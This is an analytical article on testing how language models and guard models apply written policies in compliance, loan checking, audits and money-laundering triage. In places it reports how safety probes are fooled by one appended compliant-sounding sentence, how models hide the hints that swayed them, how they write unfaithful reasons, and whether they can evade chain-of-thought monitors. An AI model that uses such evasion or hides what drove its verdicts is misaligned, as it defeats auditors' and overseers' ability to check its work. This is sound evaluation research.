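Each case complies with one rule and violates the other, and each rule is met by one case and violated by the other. A detector that uses only the case gives the same verdict under both rules, so it gets exactly two of the four cells right. A detector that uses only the rule also gets exactly two right. To get all four right, a detector has to combine the case and the rule.

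Testing one case under two opposite rules, one permissive and one prohibitive, isn't enough, because a detector could pass by learning that permissive wording means "compliant", without reading the case. Sadhu and colleagues had first built 208 pairs this way.

The crossed benchmark has 200 groups across eight domains, each combining two rules with two cases to make four items. In one group, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the two limits. The cases are a retail account and an institutional account, both dormant and each holding $2,500. A model has to identify the account type, find its limit and compare the balance with that limit. The correct answers come from arithmetic, so they don't depend on a judge's opinion.

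| Detector | Groups with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Coin toss (expected) | 6.25% |
| Bag-of-words model | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0% to 0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate verdict | 0% |
| Best probe trained on this benchmark | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 74.4% |

The near-zero scores are expected for detectors that respond to only one side. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not have scored well because they never received the rule in this audit. Llama-3.1-8B did receive it, but never got a whole group right when it had to answer immediately. It usually did when it could write out its reasoning first.

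This last result comes from only 40 groups and one prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 85%. It shows that the task is solvable, but not that reasoning always fixes the problem. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven open models on legal tasks that required them to reason and name the governing authority. The models named the right authority in at least two-thirds of answers, but replacing it changed between 0% and 77% of verdicts, depending on the model and task. An unchanged verdict can be legitimate, since two authorities can lead to the same outcome.

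Latent Policy Guard is the most surprising failure, because its developers built it to follow the policy it receives. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, had already tested other models by removing only the rule that a text violated and keeping the rest of the policy. This is a cleaner deletion test than the October one, because "safe" is the right answer under the remaining rules. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed for custom policies, switched in only 36%. Reordering the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%, although the order did not change the right answer.

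Li and colleagues trained their own guard to name the violated clause along with its verdict. When Sadhu and colleagues tested it on violating cases from the crossed benchmark, it named the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, so an auditor who checked only its citations would find little wrong. They then replaced that clause with its permissive counterpart, which made the same case compliant, but only 7.1% of the verdicts changed. Removing the clause changed 44.5%. The guard's verdict may depend mostly on whether the policy has a clause on the topic and whether the case sounds bad, and little on what the clause requires.

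On DynaBench, this guard even did worse with the correct policy than with none. Its AUROC was 91% with no policy, 68% with the correct one and 69% with one written for an unrelated case. The researchers attribute the drop to the guard's limited input length: the policy took up space and pushed out part of the conversation, which contained the giveaway words.

### Looking for the rule inside the model

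A verdict can stay the same even though the rule has changed something inside the model. To look for such an effect, Sadhu and colleagues built a difference-of-means probe. They run compliant and violating texts through a model (ten pairs are nearly enough) and record the activations at the last fragment of each text. They average the activations for each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one:

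direction = (compliant average − violating average) / length of that difference.

To score a new text, they project its activations onto this direction, multiplying each activation by the matching number in it and adding up the results. A higher score means the text looks more like the compliant examples.

The October audit uses this probe to compare the score before and after an edit to the rule:

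shift = |score with the original rule − score with the edited rule|.

As a percentage of the score's average size, the average shift was 12.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 16.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 21.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and 22.9% for Mistral-7B. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as a weak effect along the direction they measured.

A small shift in the score doesn't prove that the rule is missing from the model's internal activity. In a model with only two activations, suppose compliant texts average (3, 4) and violating texts average (1, 4). The direction is then (1, 0), and the score is the first number. If a case gives (1.5, 6) with its rule and (1.3, 2) without it, removing the rule lowers the score by only 0.2, or 13%, while the second number drops by two-thirds. The probe ignores the second number, so it misses most of the rule's effect. The researchers acknowledge that a real model could also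 hold the information in another layer or at the position of the rule's own words.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because the scores aren't centred on zero, so their average size is a poor guide to the gap between compliant and violating texts. Qwen's scores average 16.7 in size and its average shift is 2.8. If its compliant texts scored around 18 and its violating texts around 15 (invented figures), the shift would look small as a percentage but would nearly equal the gap between them. Dividing the shift by that gap would have been more informative.

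The August audit has firmer evidence about what the probe detects. The probe's AUROC was 95.2% with the correct rule, 95.5% with no rule and 95.5% with a rule from the wrong domain. When the researchers removed the case and kept the rule, it fell to 56%. The 95% is slightly inflated because the researchers choose the best layer of the model for each domain, and a random direction scores 71% when its layer is chosen the same way. The probe was also easy to fool, and anyone who can write the last line of a file could do it. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case reversed the probe's verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught, compared with 3.4% for the bag-of-words model.

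In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) independently found a similar weakness in probes for harmful requests. The probes' AUROC was above 99% on broad test data but 70% to 86% on 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, about the same topic. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Alternative probes raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

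### Larger and newer models

All five models in the October audit date from 2024, and four are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Neither audit ran a frontier model on the crossed benchmark, but Sadhu and colleagues gave their earlier, flawed pairs to GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models scored between 23% and 59%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5%. Sadhu and colleagues don't conclude that the commercial models were worse at using rules, because Llama may have been exploiting the permissive wording.

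In a related test of more recent models, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten frontier models a conversation and a written policy and asked them to list every rule the conversation broke. The policies have three levels. At the first, the rules are independent. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in invented terms so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of safety rules. The figures below are the shares of cases in which the list was exactly right.

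| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B (guard model) | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Exact match is a harsh standard for a policy with 16 to 33 rules. Language models wrote and labelled the cases, and human experts reviewed only a sample. If just 1% of the labels were wrong, about 28% of the cases at the hardest level would contain at least one error. Still, the bag-of-words shortcut in this benchmark could only have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they are low.

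At the second level, models often applied an exception that didn't hold because a phrase resembled it. In a real compliance check, this would be a silent failure, since it can waive a rule that the conversation had broken. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most at the hardest level and hardly at all with independent rules. Judging one rule at a time, together with its related exceptions, raised the guard model's exact matches at the second level from 2.0% to 42.3%.

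SafePyramid measures whether a model applies rules correctly, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the effect of deleting or reversing rules. The closest test is the swap from a strict to a lenient policy in Weng and colleagues' study, which included GPT-5.6-sol. The verdicts changed with the policy, but a change in overall strictness is easier to follow than two swapped limits in one clause.

### Testing a checker in use

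A firm can run the deletion and swap tests on its own cases without knowing the right answers, so they take little work. A low rate of changed verdicts shows the auditor where to look, though it doesn't prove that the checker is faulty. It may also expose a simple software bug. If the software drops the rule before it reaches the model, or cuts it off after 300 characters, editing the missing text will have no effect.

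Crossed groups take longer to write, but they let the auditor measure the miss rate. Two of the four cells in each group are violations, and the auditor counts how many of these the checker clears. If the checker gets 30 independent groups entirely right, its failure rate on groups of that kind could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. The best rules to use are limits that the firm sets for itself, because a model can't have learned them in training. Whenever the firm changes a limit, the auditor should repeat the test with cases that fall between the old limit and the new one.

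## Checking loan files and audit evidence against written policy

A bank's lending policy and a loan application can each run to dozens of pages, so a model has to find the relevant rule and the relevant details of the case before it can compare them. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for corporate loans at Erste Bank in Austria. Voboril built it during an internship, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and tested it on real client files.

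### From policy text to separate checks

The policy has 90 numbered paragraphs, which the model goes through one at a time. It drops any paragraph that places no concrete requirement on the content of a loan application, such as one about who may approve a loan. It then looks in sample applications for the information the requirement concerns, and drops the paragraph if it finds none. Each remaining requirement becomes a rule, stored with a description, an example, any conditions and the paragraph number.

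While writing the rules, the model can look up definitions, country-specific limits and a list of 16 policy exceptions. A policy exception is a departure from the policy that the bank may allow if the account manager documents it.

Voboril ran this extraction five times and got 34 to 36 rules each time. Of the 37 different rules that appeared, 33 came up in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. The final set contains the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs.

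These results show that the extraction is consistent, but a model can wrongly drop the same paragraph five times. The filter based on sample applications is risky because account managers may habitually leave out something the policy requires. The model may then not find it in the samples and drop the rule that would expose the omission. An expert could look for such mistakes by reading the dropped paragraphs once per policy version. The policy refers to 38 other documents, which the prototype doesn't cover.

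The model checks each application against one rule at a time. For each check, it receives the rule, the full text of the application and instructions, and returns a verdict with a justification based on the application. Voboril ran 396 checks, applying 36 rules to each of 11 applications.

| Verdict | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The application meets the rule, or the rule doesn't apply | 290 | 73.2% |
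| Policy exception | One of the listed exceptions applies | 41 | 10.4% |
| Non-compliant | The rule applies and the application doesn't meet it | 38 | 9.6% |
| Missing information | The application lacks something needed to decide | 25 | 6.3% |
| Manual review required | A person has to judge | 2 | 0.5% |

Some of the flags overlap because related rules can flag the same problem. A "compliant" verdict can mean either that a check passed or that the model decided the rule didn't apply. If the model misreads a company's total assets and concludes that a rule doesn't apply, the result looks the same as a passed check. Adding a "not applicable" verdict would let an auditor review those decisions separately.

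### The two missed exceptions

The 11 applications contained 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about, and the checker marked 11 of them.

In one of the two misses, the model correctly recognised that the exception applied but returned "compliant" because the application already mentioned it. This has some logic, since the policy requires account managers to document exceptions and this one had, but under Voboril's definitions the right verdict was "policy exception". The harm here was probably small, because a loan officer who read the application would still learn of the exception. It would be greater if the bank used the verdicts to count exceptions across all its loans, because the count would leave out the properly documented ones. Automatically comparing each justification with its verdict might catch this error, as it would have caught the Qwen model's contradictory clearances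 in Huyut's sanctions test.

The other miss concerned covenants, which are promises a borrower makes in the loan contract, such as keeping a financial ratio above a set level. The new loan had none, but the end of the application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. It did not flag the problem, although "manual review required" exists for cases like this. This miss is more worrying because nothing in the file would have alerted a reader who relied on the checker.

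### What 13 cases can establish

Finding 11 of 13 exceptions gives a recall of 85%, but so few cases leave a wide range of plausible values. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

0.846 ± 1.96 × √(0.846 × 0.154 / 13) = 65% to 104%.

Recall can't exceed 100%, so the formula doesn't suit this sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for small tests of language models and recommends alternatives, including the Wilson interval. For 11 out of 13, the Wilson interval is 58% to 96%.

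The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval is slightly wider, at 55% to 98%. A checker with recall at the lower end would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 11 or more of the 13 exceptions, and one with recall at the upper end would have the same chance of finding 11 or fewer. The prototype might therefore miss anywhere from one in 50 exceptions to almost half. Counting the recognised exception as a success raises recall to 92%, but the exact interval still runs from 64% to almost 100%. With ten times as many cases and the same 85% recall, the range would narrow to about 77% to 90%.

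Even these intervals assume that the 13 exceptions are independent and typical. The bank had already noticed all 13, and exceptions that people notice may also be easier for a model to find. The checker found others that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral, and there may be more that both missed.

### Nobody reports checking the 290 clearances

Any further misses would be among the 290 "compliant" verdicts. Voboril examined only selected findings with an expert, because classifying all of them would have taken too much work. The examples in the paper are all problems that the checker flagged, and nothing indicates that the expert reviewed the "compliant" verdicts.

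Voboril nevertheless concludes that the system tends to flag too much rather than too little. The expert did find wrong flags, but the only evidence on misses comes from the 13 known exceptions, and the checker failed to mark two of them.

One expert could have reviewed all 290 clearances in about 48 hours, at ten minutes each. A random sample of 60 would have taken ten hours, but even if it contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

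### TrustBench and its artificial evidence

Auditors can test a model on invented evidence, which lets them decide in advance what is wrong with it. *TrustBench* (Gurnaney, 2026) does this for SOC 2, a standard for auditing how service companies protect their customers' data. Each of its 20 tasks gives a model between one and eight invented documents, such as policies, system settings and access logs, and asks for an audit report. Gurnaney planted gaps in the documents for the model to find.

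The tasks have five levels of difficulty and cover eight controls, which are safeguards a company is supposed to have in place: logical access, access authorisation, system boundaries, monitoring, change management, risk assessment, vendor management, and backup and recovery.

- D1 and D2: find a gap in a single document.
- D3: compare several documents, such as a policy and the settings that contradict it.
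- D4: ignore irrelevant documents and apparent gaps that a valid exception covers.
- D5: judge whether an ambiguous problem is serious enough to report.

Three-quarters of the tasks are at D4 or D5, where the F1 score penalises false alarms as well as misses. D1 and D2 scores count only the gaps found, and D3 adds a penalty for reporting too much.

| Model | Score | Recall | Precision | Findings per task |
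|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 92% | 63% | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 94% | 47% | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 82% | 50% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 71% | 48% | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 90% | 39% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 55% | 38% | 7.2 |

The overall score is a poor guide to silent failures. GPT-4.1 and Haiku tied at 61%, but GPT-4.1 missed 29% of the gaps on average and Haiku missed 10%. Haiku lost its points by reporting twice as many findings, most of which didn't match a planted gap. GPT-4o missed almost half the gaps. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored zero at D2 because they overlooked a subtle gap in one document. Scores were lowest for risk assessment (43% on average) and vendor management (46%), though these figures combine misses and false alarms.

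Some of the false alarms may have been real problems. A program scores the reports by looking for keywords attached to each planted gap, and it counts any other finding as wrong. Gurnaney notes that Opus's extra findings often included valid observations, such as an emergency approval in a Slack message that left no audit trail. Keyword matching could also credit a report that uses the right words but reaches the wrong conclusion.

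The paper concludes that no model scores above 28% on judgment tasks, but in its own results Opus scored 91% on two of the D5 tasks. The 28% figure roughly matches the average across models on the three hardest D5 tasks, and the TrustBench project page shows GPT-5.5 reaching 57% on one of those. Low D5 scores are also hard to interpret because reasonable auditors could disagree about the answers. TrustBench's sole author wrote the answer key and ran each model once per task. The project page now covers 153 tasks. Sonnet still leads with 70%, and GPT-5.5 has moved just ahead of Opus, 64% to 63%.

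Neither study gives a bank enough evidence to choose a checker. Erste Bank's files contained a confusing leftover list of covenants that few test designers would think to invent, but the files yielded only 13 known errors. Gurnaney could plant as many errors as needed and knew where each one was, but high recall on invented documents may not carry over to real ones. An auditor can plant known violations in real files to get enough cases to measure recall on realistic material.

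### Planting violations in real files

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the images of 1% to 4% of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners. About 100 tests per screener gave a fairly reliable measure, provided the images weren't too easy. The results also predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to smuggle real items past them. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the same holds for language models checking loans.

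For loans, the auditor would take applications that an expert has already reviewed, copy them and break one rule in each copy. One copy might omit the new loan's covenants but still list those of an old loan. The auditor records the broken rule, its location and the verdict the checker should return. The auditor then runs the copies through the same software as genuine applications, with nothing to mark them as tests, and removes them before anyone makes a lending decision.

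The changes must not be recognizable as artificial. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) altered figures in the financial statements of 43 large US companies. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors in the test sample, but some altered figures had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. Once Panda rounded them, recall fell to 79%. Airport screening tests have a similar problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of the test images contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation.

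The auditor should also run the unaltered applications through the checker. In Panda's test, nine of 14 model runs flagged at least 95% of the clean statements, and seven flagged every one. Those seven had 100% recall only because they flagged everything. Many of the false alarms Panda examined arose because the simplified statements left out some items and the model treated the resulting gap in the totals as an error. The auditor should therefore count a planted violation as found only if the checker names it in the altered copy and doesn't report it in the original.

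The answer key can also be wrong. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, Xue (2026) took records of simulated trades that already broke one rule and changed one field in each. Xue later discovered that the change had broken a second rule, which the key didn't list, so models that reported it had lost points for a correct finding. A corrected experiment compared records containing one planted error with versions containing two. Adding the second error made models less likely to report the first in five of six comparisons, with a median drop of 27 percentage points. Some test files should therefore contain several violations, as real ones might.

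Checking one rule at a time, as the Erste Bank prototype does, may reduce this problem. When Xue's prompt named the rule to check, recall on records with two errors rose from 30% to 83% for one model and from 32% to 93% for the other, though Xue doesn't report false alarms for that test. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also found that models handled single rules better. GPT-4o, the best of the four older models tested, judged compliance with one accounting rule correctly 74% of the time, but identified all the violations in only 34% of cases.

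How an auditor selects planted violations can bias measured recall in either direction. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) used AI to write contradictions into real contracts and kept only those that Google's Gemini confirmed. This filter may remove the contradictions that are hardest to detect and make recall look too high. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used invented customer-service conversations and searched for violations that a judge model had missed. GPT-5 detected 78% to 84% of the violations in this test, and might do better on ordinary ones. In about 70% of the reviewed misses, it had matched the agent's reply to the wrong guideline.

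A bank could avoid both biases by basing its planted violations on past audit findings and the checker's known misses, without first testing whether a model can spot them. It would still need to review a random sample of real clearances, because planted violations cover only mistakes that someone thought of. With 36 rules, 180 planted violations would give only five per rule, which limits what the bank can learn about each one, so it should concentrate them on the rules where a miss would do the most harm.

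## Money-laundering alerts and the reasons models give

When a bank closes a money-laundering alert, the file often contains a short explanation. An auditor who reopens the case will probably start with that explanation. If a model wrote it, the auditor needs to know whether it describes how the model reached its verdict.

### From alert to closure or report

Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four consecutive days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the monitoring software raises an alert for possible structuring, which means splitting up a sum to avoid that report. An analyst reviews the account history and what the bank knows about the customer. If the customer runs a busy restaurant, the analyst may close the alert. Otherwise the analyst sends the findings to a decision maker, who may file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial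 Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

The manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, gives banks 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. The period starts only when a reviewer has judged the activity suspicious, so wrongly closing an alert never causes a missed deadline. Banks must also keep confidential whether a report exists, so few outsiders could notice a missing one.

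The written reason shows the police what looked wrong in a reported case, and lets somebody reconstruct the decision in a closed one. The manual recommends that banks record why they didn't file, but FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators have since clarified that US law doesn't require this, and that a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to write one. The European Union's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024) is stricter, requiring banks to keep a record of each assessment and the information they considered, whether or not they file a report.

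A language model can write a full paragraph for every closed alert at almost no cost, but it is hard to make that paragraph useful to an auditor.

### A triage system that has to cite its evidence

Torres and colleagues required the model to cite its evidence, then tested whether that evidence mattered. Their data are synthetic. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model fitted to confidential records from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns.

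The system handles each alert in four steps.

1. Software retrieves a bundle of evidence: policy passages, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, the relevant transactions and similar past cases. Every item has an identifier.
2. The model chooses dismiss, monitor or escalate and writes a reason, citing at least one item in each paragraph. It lists contradicting or missing evidence separately.
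3. A program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If they don't, the model has to try again.
4. The model proposes small changes that should reverse the verdict, such as removing a payment to a high-risk company. A separate rules engine or scoring model judges whether each change matters, and the triage model runs again on the altered case. The system also removes cited items to see whether the verdict and reason adjust.

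The researchers compared methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is low whenever precision or recall is low. For the fixed rules in the table, it is 2 × 0.18 × 0.78 / (0.18 + 0.78) = 29%.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and thresholds | 18% | 78% | 29% |
| Conventional model of the transaction network | 46% | 71% | 56% |
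| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 41% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 59% |
| Full system with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 62% |

The rules have the worst F1 but the best recall. Out of 500 suspicious alerts, the rules would miss 110, the full system 125, and the language model alone 200. But the rules would also raise about 1,780 false alarms, compared with about 330 for the full system. Many banks would happily miss 15 more suspicious alerts to avoid about 1,450 false alarms, but they should know that they are making that trade, and they can't see it from F1.

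Recall here counts only escalations, so a suspicious alert marked "monitor" counts as a miss, although someone would probably look at it again. Torres and colleagues don't report how many suspicious alerts the system dismissed outright, the figure that matters most for silent failures.

The three-point F1 gain attributed to the counterfactual checks is also uncertain. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and some of the gain may come from the separate scoring model in the fourth step, which could learn from labelled alerts and help with the verdicts.

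### What the citation scores detect

| Measure | Model alone | With evidence | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Evidence support | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Faithfulness when evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Finds a change that reverses the verdict | 28% | 41% | 58% |

Citation validity is the share of cited items that exist in the bundle, so it detects invented sources. A high score is to be expected when a program has already rejected answers with invented citations. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose cited item contains the names and numbers in the sentence. It detects made-up details but not bad inferences. For example, "The $9,500 deposits match her restaurant's takings" would pass if the cited record contained the figure $9,500, whether or not the deposits matched the takings.

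The removal test comes closest to measuring faithfulness, meaning whether a stated reason reflects how the model made its decision. The researchers delete an important cited item and rerun the model. A faithful model stops citing the item and adjusts its reason or verdict in the expected direction. The full system's 76% may overstate its faithfulness, because the system already uses a similar check while preparing its answers. The last measure reveals less about the triage model's reasons than it appears to, because a change counts as valid when it alters the separate validator's result.

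A reason can pass all these tests and still leave out the decisive fact. Suppose the model dismisses the restaurant owner's alert and correctly cites her business licence and last year's takings, but the bundle also contains a notice that the restaurant closed in March. Every citation is valid, and removing the licence might well change the verdict. Such omissions are hard to spot. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites a benchmark on which judges detected incomplete justifications of rule-governed decisions at close to chance. A better test is to run the model with and without the closure notice and compare the verdicts. Correct citations alone are weak evidence, since the compliance guard named the right clause but kept its verdict when researchers reversed the clause.

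### Tracing stolen cryptocurrency

Public blockchains allow tests on real laundering, because anyone can read the transactions. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfer records. The task is closer to an investigation than to triage. A model starts with 1 to 93 known transfers, searches the records with software tools, and submits a list of the transfers it classifies as part of the incident, along with a reason for stopping. The researchers score the list against labels from two earlier tracing studies.

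OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through each case once, with a limit of 50 rounds of searching. On average, its precision was 81%, its recall 60% and its F1 58%. The paper's abstract gives the precision and a "query coverage" of 85%. Query coverage differs from recall because it includes every relevant transfer that appeared in the search results, even those the model left out of its list.

The averages also give an incident with 20 relevant transfers the same weight as one with 431,719. Across all cases combined, the model found about 12,000 of 691,539 relevant transfers, or less than 2%. Five cases show how differently it failed.

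| Incident | Relevant transfers | Share retrieved | Submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | 431,719 | 0.6% | 1,800 | 85% | 0.4% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2.2% | 2,085 | 94% | 1.0% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 6 | 17% | 0.5% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 100% | 648 | 8% | 94% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 712 | 100% | 65% |

In the Upbit and Bybit cases, the model hardly searched the network. An investigator who checked the Bybit list would find that 94% of it was right and might not suspect that 99% of the relevant transfers were missing. The round limit doesn't fully explain why the model searched so little. It stopped the Upbit search after 34 rounds, although its instructions were to continue while promising branches remained.

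In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved every relevant transfer but submitted only the one it had received as a starting clue. In the Bitpoint case, it submitted hundreds of unrelated transfers.

Some of the omissions are defensible. In the Lendf.Me case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the model saw and left out moved no money. In the Vulcan Forged case, the model excluded some payments because the stolen funds had mixed with other money and it couldn't confirm the connection.

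High precision also hid large differences between models. In the Bybit case, the lists submitted by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were both over 90% correct. Sol retrieved slightly more of the relevant transfers than Astra, but it submitted fewer than 5% of those it retrieved, while Astra submitted 52%. Fu and colleagues' software logged every search, so they could tell whether a model had never retrieved a missing transfer or had retrieved it and left it out, without relying on the model's account of why it stopped.

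### Why a plausible reason may not be the real one

A language model writes a reason by producing text that fits what came before. A reason written after the verdict can't have caused it. Even when the reason comes first, something else in the file, such as an earlier analyst's reassuring note, may already have settled the outcome, and the model can produce a sensible argument for dismissing the alert without mentioning that note. Training doesn't necessarily correct this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites research which found that developers tune models' explanations of themselves to be plausible, which makes them somewhat less faithful.

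Some banks use one system to make a decision and another to write the reason for it. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes institutions experimenting with language models that turn a conventional model's scores into prose for compliance staff. Readers may find this prose persuasive whether or not it reflects how the model reached its score. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules (people who move criminals' money through their accounts) and cites a survey in which over 90% of non-experts found explanations of this kind convincing.

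In the hint experiments described earlier, researchers look at cases where a suggested answer changed the model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions the suggestion. For the two 2025 models, the reasoning mentioned it in less than 40% of these cases.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), so the best newer models did much better than the two from 2025. But the rate was only 53.9% for hints that exploit sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people, and 35.5% for those that exploit the tendency to stay consistent. An earlier analyst's opinion in a customer file probably resembles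 these two types most.

Some of the apparent concealment may be chance. With only one run of each version, a random switch to the suggested answer would look as if the model had followed the hint without disclosing it. This is a bigger problem for models that rarely follow hints, because random switches make up a larger share of their apparent concealment.

A faithful reason can still support a wrong verdict. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness as how much a model's answer depended on steps that shouldn't logically have supported it. Models tended to be more uncertain when their answers were more unfaithful, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80, but unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. A bank therefore can't use a faithfulness score to find the money laundering its model missed.

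### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Defenders of written reasoning reply that the hint tests use questions that are too easy, because a model can adopt a suggested answer without writing out any reasoning. On a harder problem, it may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, since it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each piece of text. When it does, the written steps help produce the verdict, so a reader can check part of how the model reached it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) makes this argument.

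The crossed compliance rules, which Llama-3.1-8B could apply only when it reasoned in writing first, are an example of such a task.

How much this helps a bank depends on how hard its alerts are. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best frontier models could reliably follow five or six linked facts without written reasoning. Tracing a payment to a company, the company to its owner and the owner to a sanctions list takes only three. A frontier model might therefore settle many ordinary alerts without needing the reasoning it writes, and the number of such alerts will probably grow as models improve. Following stolen funds through hundreds of accounts takes many more links, so a model would probably need its written reasoning there.

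Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to reach a verdict, that reasoning can include the steps it needed and still omit the analyst's note that decided a close case. An auditor with access to the full reasoning can test whether a written calculation affects the verdict by changing an intermediate figure, such as the total of the cash deposits, and letting the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same when the new total should reverse it, the calculation probably had little effect.

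### Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

Many banks rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. The best recent experiment on whether people do so is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which studied debt cases in a Los Angeles court. A creditor can win a default judgment when the person it sues doesn't respond, so court staff have to check the paperwork without the defendant's help. The court had granted all 92 requests in the researchers' sample, although six had defects that should have stopped them.

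The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and linked its explanation to quotations in the filings. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Each group completed 204 reviews. Three trained annotators decided the correct answers by majority vote.

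| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |
| Of these, amounts that didn't match the complaint, out of 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Of these, unproven debtor addresses, out of 19 | 13 | 12 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points across requirements, and reviewers were 26% faster. The defect counts, calculated from the recall that the paper reports for each requirement, are less conclusive because six of the eight extra defects were of one type and reliably detecting a nine-point difference would take roughly 300 defects per group. The website also marked any unanswered requirement as "satisfied" when time ran out, so the slower group may have missed some defects because it hadn't finished.

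Reviewers corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. However, students without the assistant tended to get slightly more of those same items right, so the advice misled some reviewers who would otherwise have decided correctly. Worledge and colleagues had added the quotations to limit this effect, because earlier studies found that free-form explanations increase people's reliance on wrong advice. They didn't test a version without quotations, so the experiment can't show how much the quotations helped.

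Over-reliance could be worse in a bank. The assistant was wrong on between 2% and 13% of decisions, depending on the requirement, so students regularly had reason to check it. In the earlier example of a bank with 98,700 cleared alerts, only about one clearance in 500 was wrong. A reviewer who agreed with every clearance would almost always be right and might soon stop reading closely. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which interviewed 25 people who work in security operations, found that over-reliance on models was a central concern there too.

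Banks may not notice the problem if they only ask staff whether the model is useful. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated drafts of suspicious activity reports at 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved. These ratings don't measure whether an investigator would catch a wrong recommendation, and the drafts concern cases the bank has already decided to report.

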